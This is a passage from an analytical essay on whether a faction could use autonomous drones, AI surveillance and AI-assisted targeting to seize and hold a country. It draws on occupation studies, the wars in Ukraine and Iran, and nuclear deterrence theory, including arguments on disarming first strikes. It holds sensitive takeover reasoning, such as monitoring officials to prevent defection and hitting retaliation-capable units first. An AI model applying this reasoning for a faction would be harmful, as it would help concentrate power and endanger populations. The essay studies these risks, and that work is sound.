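The profit argument applies less to a faction that cares little about profit. Someone who mainly wants to stay in power, or fears prison after losing it, may accept a much poorer country. Indonesia kept East Timor for 24 years although the occupation became an embarrassment and a strain on its economy.

### Twenty for every thousand people

Occupation studies also suggest how many soldiers and police it takes to control a population. In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, compared the forces that governments had used to keep order. Peaceful countries manage with two or three police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 when it fought insurgents in Malaya and Northern Ireland. Military planners later used 20 per 1,000 as a rule of thumb for difficult operations.

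At 20 personnel per 1,000 people, a force for 340 million Americans would number 6.8 million. Davidson's guess of 10,000 drones for a coup is one drone for every 34,000 people. The table's figures for American forces are approximate.

| Force | Size | Per 1,000 Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's drones for a coup | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| All US police officers | 0.8 million | 2.4 |
| US police and armed forces, with reserves | 2.9 million | 8.5 |
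| Quinlivan's ratio for a difficult case | 6.8 million | 20 |
| Amodei's imagined drone army | 10 million | 29 |

The 10,000 drones fall short of Quinlivan's ratio by a factor of 680. Even if every American soldier, reservist and police officer obeyed the faction, it would have less than half of what the ratio requires. But Washington has about 700,000 inhabitants, so 10,000 drones would amount to 14 per 1,000 there. The same force could be strong in the capital but far too small to control the rest of the country, so an estimate of the force needed to seize power is of little use in estimating the force needed to consolidate it.

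In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Denser forces tended to do better, but Friedman found no ratio, including 20 per 1,000, that reliably separated success from failure. Northern Ireland had about 20 per 1,000 at the height of the conflict, and the violence still went on for decades. Other governments have won with much lower ratios. A faction could also face less armed resistance than the British did, especially if it claimed to be the lawful government. The ratio is still a useful warning that 10,000 soldiers or weapons would be very few for a country of that size.

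### Whether a drone can do a soldier's job

These ratios count people, and a drone isn't equivalent to a person. It is probably better than a soldier at patrolling, because it moves faster and can watch a whole street from above. It can also be on duty for about as much of the day. A small drone that flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour is in the air a third of the time, the same share that a soldier on eight-hour shifts works.

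Searching is harder, because a drone can fly through a house but can't look under the floorboards or empty a cupboard. Arrests are harder still. A drone can order someone to walk to a police station and threaten to kill them if they refuse, and many people would obey. But someone or something still has to lock them up, feed them and guard them. If a thousand people refuse together, drones can only kill them or leave them alone, whereas police can drag them away. A force with so few choices would probably kill more people than it intended to, including people whose work it needed.

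Administration is mostly paperwork, so AI may be better suited to it than to arrests. Software could issue permits, collect taxes and stop the salaries or bank payments of people who disobey. The faction could then punish millions of people at once, and less harshly than by shooting them. A central bank would also find it much harder to refuse the faction money, as the central bank refused Kapp, if the faction controlled the software and the banks still worked.

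Capable humanoid robots would remove many of the limits on searches and arrests. But the faction would need millions of them, along with factories and mechanics to keep them running, unless it found a way to control the population with fewer.

### Surveillance in place of numbers

AI surveillance might let a faction control a population with a smaller force. Occupying forces are large partly because they don't know who their opponents are. They have to guard bridges and search cars because any driver might be carrying a bomb. If the faction knew who was organising against it, it could concentrate on those people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government. This would prevent the mass participation that civil resistance depends on, so the faction might never have to test whether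 its machines would fire on a crowd.

The number of people per drone could vary widely. If 12 million people are already on the streets, 10,000 drones amount to one for every 1,200 people. If the movement has only 50,000 organisers and the faction can find them all, there is one drone for every five organisers. Modern movements may be easier to find than older ones because, as Chenoweth notes, organising online also exposes people to surveillance.

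But it is hard to identify organisers accurately. In a population of 340 million, a system that correctly identified 99% of organisers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would catch 49,500 of 50,000 organisers. It would also flag about 3.4 million innocent people, or about 69 for every organiser it caught. Even a faction that didn't mind the injustice would have a practical reason to avoid these errors, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey. Better AI could reduce the errors by combining data on messages, movements and purchases, and the faction could investigate the most likely suspects first. Stephan and Chenoweth left open whether governments that can tell their opponents from bystanders avoid the backlash that usually follows repression. That question is important here because AI might make such selective repression much easier.

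East Germany attempted thorough surveillance without AI. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, or one person for every 60 inhabitants. AI could replace most of the people who listened to calls and opened letters, and phones and cameras could replace many informants. But when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the authorities had expected the protest and had thousands of armed police and soldiers waiting. Local officials decided not to use force, which suggests that the Stasi's failure was not mainly a lack of information. A faction with autonomous weapons could remove that hesitation as well as the need for informants.

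Myanmar is a more recent case in which surveillance alone did not keep an army in control of the whole country. Waging Nonviolence's *Lessons for nonviolent activism in an era of digital authoritarianism* (2022) reports that the army used Western-made surveillance technology against opponents of its 2021 coup. The army suppressed the street protests, but many of the protesters joined armed groups in the countryside, and the army lost control of large parts of the country. Identifying people in the cities was easier than reaching them in the mountains. Drones might make it easier to reach them there, depending on how well the rebels could shoot down or jam the drones.

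A faction might get the most from surveillance by watching its own officials. There are far fewer of them than citizens, they mostly use systems the government already controls, and their defection can be decisive. Monitoring them could also make a takeover last longer. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites a study of 96 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019, which found that nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule. It adds that other studies have found that most countries where democracy broke down eventually reversed course, especially in the last 30 years. Such recoveries often begin when a ruler dies, the economy fails or powerful supporters fall out. AI surveillance could make it much harder for unhappy officials to discover that they agree with one another.

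## Observations from recent wars fought with drones and autonomous weapons

A faction's ability to hold a city with drones depends partly on how well drones work against people who jam them, shoot at them and hide from them. The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide much evidence of this, although nearly all of it comes from fighting between states rather than within them.

### How autonomous the weapons are

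Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of the nearly two million drones the government ordered in 2024, only about 10,000, or roughly 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance. That guidance covered only the final approach, at most the last kilometre. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, concluded that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the AI wasn't good enough.

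A year later, however, Bondar (2026) judged in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, a small attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took captured V2Us apart found a computer able to run image-recognition software, but no parts through which an operator could control the drones. The drones also flew in groups and seem to have kept track of one another through visual markings.

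The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. The drones were Molniyas, cheap aircraft made largely of foam and plywood. They had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone sent out no radio signals. Each wreck the reporters saw contained an Nvidia minicomputer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. The one from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could look at the terrain images that help the drone stay on course and at code showing which kinds of target it could recognise.

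An operator apparently programs Russia's experimental AI-controlled drone to fly to a particular site, where the software picks an object to hit, such as a propane tank. On 6 July, one of these drones failed to get round a building and missed its intended target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts that three people were running for shelter nearby.

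Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story, and the published photographs don't include the wreck of the drone that killed the three. But nobody could probably have steered a drone without an antenna, unless investigators overlooked a cable. It is less clear how much the drone decided. Somebody chose the petrol station, and the software chose among the objects there. That meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it is much simpler than telling a loyal officer from a rebellious one.

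Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. Ukraine may have done this earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones in a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially says it fields no such weapons.

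Ukraine uses an American-designed attack drone called the Hornet, whose software proposes targets for an operator to approve. If the Hornet loses contact, it selects a target and attacks by itself, according to The Insider's *General AI*. Russian jamming can therefore turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. Officers who tried to stop a coup by cutting the plotters' radio links might face the same problem, because they would also cut off the only people able to call the drones back.

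Robots with no crew aboard are much more common than robots with no human operator. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position without infantry. But in a comparable attack in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control. Danylo Tsvok, who runs Ukraine's defence AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

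### Jamming, cables and onboard guidance

Both sides want autonomy largely because of jamming. A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the pilot loses the video feed, control of the drone, or both. According to Euromaidan Press, soldiers adapted hobby drones for military use in 2022, and jammers spread along the front in 2023. The jamming became so dense that thousands of drones crashed before reaching a target, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

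In 2024 Russia introduced drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly. The pilot's commands travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. But the cable's weight shortens the flight and reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry.

Onboard guidance can steer a drone without a radio link or a cable. In the mass-produced Molniya, the pilot finds a target through the camera and locks onto it. The software then follows that patch of the image, which stands out from its background, and steers the drone into the target even if the signal is lost. Bondar explains that this basic version can't recognise objects. It doesn't need to tell a tank from a tractor, because the pilot has already done so. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia could recognise types of object, which removes the need for a pilot at the end of the flight.

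The Molniya, a simple Russian attack drone, is cheap enough to use in large numbers. Early Molniyas cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even if every Molniya had cost $5,000, they would have cost $11 million in total, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

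Jamming doesn't blind the cameras used in AI guidance, so defenders have had to look for other methods. A convincing dummy can fool a camera, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses decoys as a possible answer to AI guidance. Ukraine also uses small, fast drones to ram or blow up other drones. These have helped its air force raise its interception rate for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, from 83% to 91% in six months, according to The Insider. The number that get through therefore fell from 170 to 90 in every thousand, a gain Russia could cancel by launching almost twice as many.

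An attacker could also use ballistic missiles, which are far too fast for interceptor drones. Russia's combined drone and missile attacks came to rely on them in summer 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026). Ukraine needs expensive foreign missiles to stop them, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said in August that it was receiving little more than a third as many as at the start of the year, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 8, 2026* (2026).

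### Whether drones favour attack or defence

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and the front has barely moved. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had captured about 0.8% of Ukraine in 2025 while suffering roughly 415,000 killed and wounded. That area is about 4,800 square kilometres, so Russia suffered around 86 casualties per square kilometre captured. In late August 2026, Russia was still attacking the two ends of a fortified belt of cities in Donetsk, the main objective of its spring and summer offensive, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 26, 2026* (2026).

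Drones partly explain why attacks have been slow. Observers can spot a column of tanks from the air soon after it gathers, and cheap drones can then hit the vehicles one at a time. Russian soldiers therefore often advance in groups of two or three, while the defenders can stay in a cellar. Ukraine has also used drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. But mines, artillery and exhaustion would have slowed attacks anyway, and the front was already fairly static in 2023, when neither side had nearly as many drones.

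Long-range drones have helped attackers more. Since March 2026 Ukraine has regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres beyond the front. Drones can set fire to a refinery at that distance, but they can't occupy it.

Scholars were already debating whether drones had transformed war before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four co-authors tested the common claims that drones favour attackers, let weak armies match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They studied the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Turkish-made drones had destroyed many armoured vehicles on camera. They found that the drones did well against air defences that were old, sparse or badly coordinated, but otherwise suffered heavy losses. They argue that air warfare is still a contest between hiding and finding,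 and that drones need skilled crews and support from other forces to win it.

Those were mostly large aircraft that cost millions of dollars each, so the findings may not apply to a disposable $300 drone. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones failed to reach a target. Jakub Jajcay, a former volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, reported similar results that year in the online magazine War on the Rocks. About 43% of his team's flights hit their intended targets, but the figure fell to 20–30% when he included requests the team had to turn down because of weather, jamming or faulty equipment. At that rate, a force of 10,000 drones could make 2,000 to 3,000 hits.

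More recent work differs mostly on what counts as a revolution. The Australian Army Research Centre sees a "structural shift", in which armies depend on how quickly they can design, build and adapt drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* pointed out in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings. Both views can be true, since cheap piloted drones had already changed the fighting before AI had a large role in it.

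Calcara and colleagues rejected the claims that drones favor attackers, help the weak, and eliminate close combat. The first claim still looks wrong on land. The second looks more plausible than it did in 2022, because Ukraine has held off a larger army and used sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base. On the third, robots have captured a position, but people still do nearly all the work of taking and holding ground.

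### Three attacks that relied on surprise or speed

A coup is more like a surprise attack than trench warfare. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the border, with 117 small drones. Ukraine's security service had spent about eighteen months smuggling them into Russia and hiding them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorry drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan parked the cabins near the bases, the roofs opened, and the drones flew out. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. The pilots connected to the drones through Russia's mobile phone networks, and software could reportedly guide a drone if the signal failed.

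Israel did something similar in Iran twelve days later. Its agents had brought explosive drones and other weapons into the country, and then launched them at air defences and missile launchers while about 200 aircraft attacked from outside. ProPublica later reported that around 70 commandos took part on the ground. Disabling the air defences made the aircraft safer, and disabling the launchers weakened Iran's ability to retaliate.

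The US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 relied more on speed. An AI system called Maven helped American forces generate more than 1,000 targets a day. Moffett notes that in the first 100 hours they bombed more targets than the coalition against Islamic State had in six months. Maven recommends targets and people approve them, so the war was mostly not fought with autonomous weapons in the strict sense.

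| Attack | Damage | Retaliation | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine on Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft; US officials estimated about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed | More than 400 drones and 40 missiles in one night | No change of government or territory |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Several top commanders killed; Israel claimed over half of Iran's missile launchers | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones in 12 days | Government survived; Israel held no territory |
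| United States and Israel on Iran, from February 2026 | Thousands of targets hit; Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed | Missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and Gulf states; severe disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | Khamenei's son succeeded him; the attackers held no territory by the April ceasefire |

The confirmed damage in Russia was about half of what Ukraine claimed. It was still significant for an attack with 117 drones, because Russia no longer builds most of the bombers they hit. Russia's land-based and submarine-based nuclear missiles were unharmed, and it replied with conventional weapons.

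The threat of retaliation didn't prevent any of these attacks. Ukraine was already under bombardment, so Russia had limited ways to make things worse. Israel and the United States expected Iran to fire missiles and judged that they could withstand the damage. Israel's agents also reduced the retaliation by attacking the launchers first, although Iran still fired hundreds of missiles. A faction might similarly strike first at the units most able to hit back, so the strength of those units before the attack is not a reliable measure of what they could do afterwards.

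Killing Iran's leaders was also not enough to bring down its government. It had rules for choosing a new supreme leader, thousands of officials who depended on the regime, and security forces that could still repress opponents. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success.

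In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, using AI in the operation. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, kept most of the government in place and made concessions to Washington. An attacker who can frighten an existing administration into cooperating doesn't need to replace it. That would suit a faction with few people of its own, although the United States also had leverage from a fleet offshore and control over much of Venezuela's oil trade.

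Fast targeting also led to mistakes. On the first day of the war in Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still recorded as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data rather than the software. A faction that gave its drones a list of opponents' homes would also have outdated data whenever somebody moved. It would need to avoid mistaken strikes that enraged soldiers and officials who had not yet taken sides.

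### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

When the film *Slaughterbots* came out in 2017, its critics and makers had little evidence about how well defences would work against a swarm. Paul Scharre argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that armies were already developing ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and would develop more if the threat grew. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who appears at the end of the film, replied there with three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute. They doubted that these defences would stop a large attack, and worried mainly that a few people could launch a million autonomous drones.

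Scharre was right that defences would appear. Ukrainians have hung nets over many kilometres of road, and the interception rate for Shaheds is higher than most people would have expected in 2017. But jamming, which was one of the most promising defences then, is becoming less effective because autonomous drones need no pilot, as the film's makers expected. The Shahed is also a large, noisy aircraft that flies for hours before reaching its target, so defenders have far more time to respond than they would against palm-sized drones released down the street.

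Scharre had also doubted that governments would mass-produce small drones to kill civilians in large numbers, but the drones they mass-produced to kill soldiers have endangered civilians too. Russian pilots have used such drones to chase and kill civilians in the streets of Kherson, and in 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that these killings were crimes against humanity. But each drone had a pilot, so the number of victims still depended on how many pilots were willing to kill civilians.

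High interception rates also depend on having enough interceptors. Suppose 1,000 drones attack at once and the defenders have 500 interceptors, each of which works 90% of the time. The defenders would stop about 450 drones, or 45% of the attack, and about 550 would get through. The defences at the Russian bomber bases stopped a much smaller share because they were not ready for small drones launched from nearby.

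Only an attack by thousands of autonomous drones that coordinate with one another would settle the dispute, and nobody has launched one yet. Developers have promised swarms for years. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised a swarm of up to ten drones in 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it by 2026. The group of ten drones that Kokhanovskyy described and the V2U groups are much smaller than the swarm in the film.

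A defence against a real swarm might have to be autonomous too. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that if a person has to approve every shot during a mass drone attack, more people may die than if a supervised system fires within fractions of a second under rules set in advance. Pentagon policy already allows such systems to defend bases. The argument is persuasive, but it gives governments a good reason to put autonomous interceptors around their own capitals in peacetime. A faction that gained control of them could shoot down the drones, and perhaps the helicopters, of units coming to the government's aid.

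### Why armies adopt autonomy slowly

Most of Forethought's routes to a coup require an army that has already automated much of its force. Steckler, who served as an army aviation officer and interviewed American and Ukrainian specialists, explains why the US military is far from that point. Its AI systems mostly help people sort through data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and its drones still need a lot of attention from pilots.

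Decades of military dominance have left the United States with settled habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. Pilots whose careers depend on flying, for example, have little reason to welcome machines that don't need pilots. Steckler expects a war with a country like China to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, because everyone would want the new weapons. But some of the parts now come from China and have no ready substitute. Factories would also have to expand enormously, and the army would have to reorganise its units, training and supply around machines it had barely used.

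Russia has managed some of this faster by letting volunteers and civilian engineers do the inventing. They built the first Molniyas in garages. Once the drone proved useful, the government paid for mass production, and within sixteen months of the first reports from the battlefield the army was launching more than 2,000 a month. Kronshtadt followed the traditional path of state contracts and ambitious announcements, and by August 2025 observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

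Sanctions have not kept American components out of Russian drones. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in the drones, and more than half came from companies based in the United States. Most of these components are ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep from a large country at war and would be even harder to keep from a group inside the United States.

Slow adoption of autonomous weapons mostly helps prevent a takeover, because it gives legislators and courts more time to decide whose orders the weapons should follow before there are enough of them to matter in a takeover. But a major war could remove the obstacles to adoption in a few months, when few people would want to discuss the danger from their own commander-in-chief. Steckler recommends improving the Pentagon's testing and oversight rather than abolishing them, partly because soldiers won't use weapons they don't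 trust. The Pentagon's testers would also be among the people best placed to notice that a weapon obeyed someone it shouldn't.

A private faction could ignore military procedure, but it would still need parts, factories and somewhere to test its weapons. Molniya's inventors tested theirs in a war, and soldiers told them what broke. A company that built drones in secret would not get that feedback, so it would have to find its mistakes during the coup itself.

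### A faction striking from within

Wars between states provide good evidence of how often drones fail, what they cost, how quickly an army uses them up and how many people they still need. The attack on the Russian bombers used 117 pilots, and other people planned it, built the cabins and smuggled them across the border. Autonomous drones would not need pilots, and a general who already commanded a drone unit near the capital would not need smugglers either.

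A faction would also benefit much more from surprise. Ukraine and Russia took about a year for each major step from jamming to fiber-optic cables to onboard guidance, while a coup may be over in a day. Guards at a parliament in peacetime would mostly have to fight with the equipment they already had. Kyiv's high interception rate after four years of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a city that has never had to defend itself against drones could stop them.

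The defender's advantage seen in Ukraine might also help the faction after the first hours. Once it has taken the capital, it becomes the defender, and the loyal brigades have to advance through streets monitored by its drones. How long it could hold out depends on its supply of drones. Ukraine built about 12,300 a day in 2025 for a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres, or about ten per kilometre per day. At that rate, Davidson's 10,000 drones would last nine or ten days along the Beltway, the 103-kilometre ring road around Washington. That might be long enough if the other units are still undecided, but an army determined to retake the city could wait for the drones to run out.

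These wars provide much less evidence about loyalty. Iranian officers under American bombs knew who the enemy was and had no prospect of a career under the attackers. An officer in a coup may not know which side is lawful or which one the other brigades support. The Iranian government's survival is therefore weak evidence that a government would survive an attack by its own guards. We also can't infer from Iran's retaliation whether an army would bombard its own capital while its soldiers' families were there.

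Telling the two sides apart would be harder for the machines as well. The Hornet's software identifies Russian military vehicles by their black number plates and the letters V and Z painted on their sides. In a coup, both sides would drive the same vehicles and wear the same uniforms, and some units would change sides during the day. The faction could mark its own forces, but its opponents could easily copy the marks. The faction could tell its drones to attack anything that moved towards the palace, but they might then kill a general coming to join it.

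## Nuclear retaliation: deterrence theory and technical assessments

The threat of Iranian missiles did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking in 2026, but nuclear missiles would have been a stronger deterrent. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a faction that captured one of these states and tried to expand might have to face the other eight. People who doubt that anyone could conquer the world with autonomous weapons rely heavily on the threat of nuclear retaliation.

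### Why a weaker state can deter a stronger one

A country normally has to defeat an enemy's forces before it can do much damage to the enemy's cities, but nuclear missiles let it skip that step. Suppose a strong state has 3,000 warheads and a weak one has 100, of which 20 would survive any attack. If the strong state attacks, it could lose 20 cities, and its thousands of remaining warheads could not protect them. Second-strike capability therefore depends much more on how many weapons would survive than on the balance between the two arsenals. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, notes that tens of warheads, or the low hundreds, could be enough to destroy a society.

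In March 2026 Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits how much a country could gain from any lead in AI. Winter-Levy described disputes between nuclear states as a balance of nerves. The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, and a country usually cares more about its own survival than a rival cares about conquering it.

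Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war, while in a conquest the stronger state would gain 10 and the weaker one would lose 90. The stronger state should give up once the risk of nuclear war passes about 1%, but the weaker one should hold out until it reaches about 9%. If the weaker state can raise the risk to 5%, for example by putting its missiles on alert, it should win the dispute.

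The size of the two economies doesn't affect this calculation. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output but can't make it give up things it cares about. If an AI boom multiplied American output by ten, the United States would still be no more willing to lose Los Angeles.

People disagree about how many warheads have to survive to deter an attack. China has about 600, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. An attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave 60, and one that destroyed 99% would leave six. Most academic theorists think an attacker gains nothing meaningful by reducing the arsenal from 600 to 60. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A faction that shared this assumption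 would be tempted by a less effective attack than one that agreed with the theorists.

### How an attacker might avoid retaliation

An attacker could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying the weapons before they are launched, stopping the launch order from reaching them, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

Missile silos are easy to find, but destroying one takes an almost direct hit. The missiles that Russia and China carry on trucks are hard to find, though easy to destroy once located. AI could search satellite images for them far faster than human analysts can. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker then has to send the location to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. A truck driving at 60 km/h could be 20 kilometres away after 20 minutes. Defenders can also hang nets over roads or build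 decoy trucks, neither of which requires good AI.

Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects them to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. New sensors are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast than across a distant ocean, so they should help Russia and China protect their submarines more than they help the United States find them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that of the technologies that might make the oceans transparent, only AI analysis of passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that keeping submarines hidden may become impossible.

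An attacker who can't destroy the weapons might still be able to prevent leaders from ordering their use. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disrupt command, and the hardest to assess. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network, because the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. Even a successful attack on command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which by most accounts would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond.

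Missile defence has to work in under half an hour. Govind Pimpale, of the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 96% if their failures were independent, but the 44 would then cover only 11 warheads, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

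### Ten submarines

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives, carrying enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

Independence means that losing one submarine doesn't change the chance of losing the others. This is a reasonable assumption if the attacker has to hunt them one at a time, but not if a single breakthrough, such as a satellite radar that can detect submarines' wakes, reveals the whole fleet. Suppose the new method has a 95% chance of working and finds either every submarine or none. Each submarine is still 95% likely to be lost, but now the chance of losing all ten is also 95%.

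The assumption that each submarine's survival is independent of the others' can be even more misleading when submarines seem safe. If an attacker had only a 50% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the defender might calculate that the chance of losing all ten was about one in a thousand. If there were also a 10% chance that the attacker had secretly found a way to see them all, the true chance of losing all ten would be about a hundred times higher.

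| Attacker's chances | Chance that all ten are lost |
|---|---|
| 95% against each, independently | 60% |
| 99.5% against each, independently | 95% |
| One method that finds all or none, 95% likely to work | 95% |
| 50% against each, independently | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of a secret method that finds all | 10% |

Relying on a shared weakness is also risky for the attacker. If the attacker detects all ten submarines through the same kind of signal, one method of hiding or faking that signal could save them all. The attacker might not discover the method until the surviving submarines fired.

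*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a first strike. If *s* is the chance of complete success, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack, the prize must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. If *I* is ignored and *D* is the destruction of one's own country, valued at 100, the prize must be worth about 67 when the chance of success is 60%, but only about 5 when it is 95%.

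A breakthrough in detection is therefore very dangerous if the attacker trusts it. But nobody can test a disarming attack in advance, and the attacker must allow that the defender may know about the method and have countered it. If the chance of that is one in three, the 95% falls to 63%, and the prize must again be worth more than half of *D*.

The number of submarines at sea also matters. Most countries keep only some of theirs on patrol in peacetime, and those in port are easy targets. If only two of the ten were at sea, the attacker would have a 90% chance of getting both, even without a common weakness. Partly for this reason, Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack would come without warning, during peacetime.

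### Whether AI could do it in time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known people to predict that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claims that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of a few months might be enough. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises his argument that superintelligent AI would find an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones.

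*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also discusses the threat from small drones and from autonomous weapons that could disable command centres very quickly. But the drones would have to be near their targets already or cross a border undetected, and flying drones can't reach a submarine on patrol. Superintelligence might solve these problems in ways we can't predict, as Aschenbrenner could reply, but we can't estimate how likely that is without knowing what the solutions would be.

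Pimpale's argument requires much less from AI. The long assessment and a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), both assume AI that can automate much of engineering without being superintelligent. The attacker would use technologies that engineers already understand, such as radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in orbit. Nobody has built enough of them because they cost too much, but much of that cost is design, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need another two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, and sets the scenario in the mid-2030s.

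Missile defence is crucial to this plan because a first strike will probably miss some of the enemy's weapons. At present, a defender who adds a $10 million interceptor for every $1 million missile will lose the arms race, but if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win it.

Pimpale calculates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, assuming that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000, and that launches cost $100 per kilogram. Launches now cost about $1,600 per kilogram, and the interceptors planned in the 1980s would have cost roughly $1 million each in today's money. At those prices, the total would be $260 billion. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

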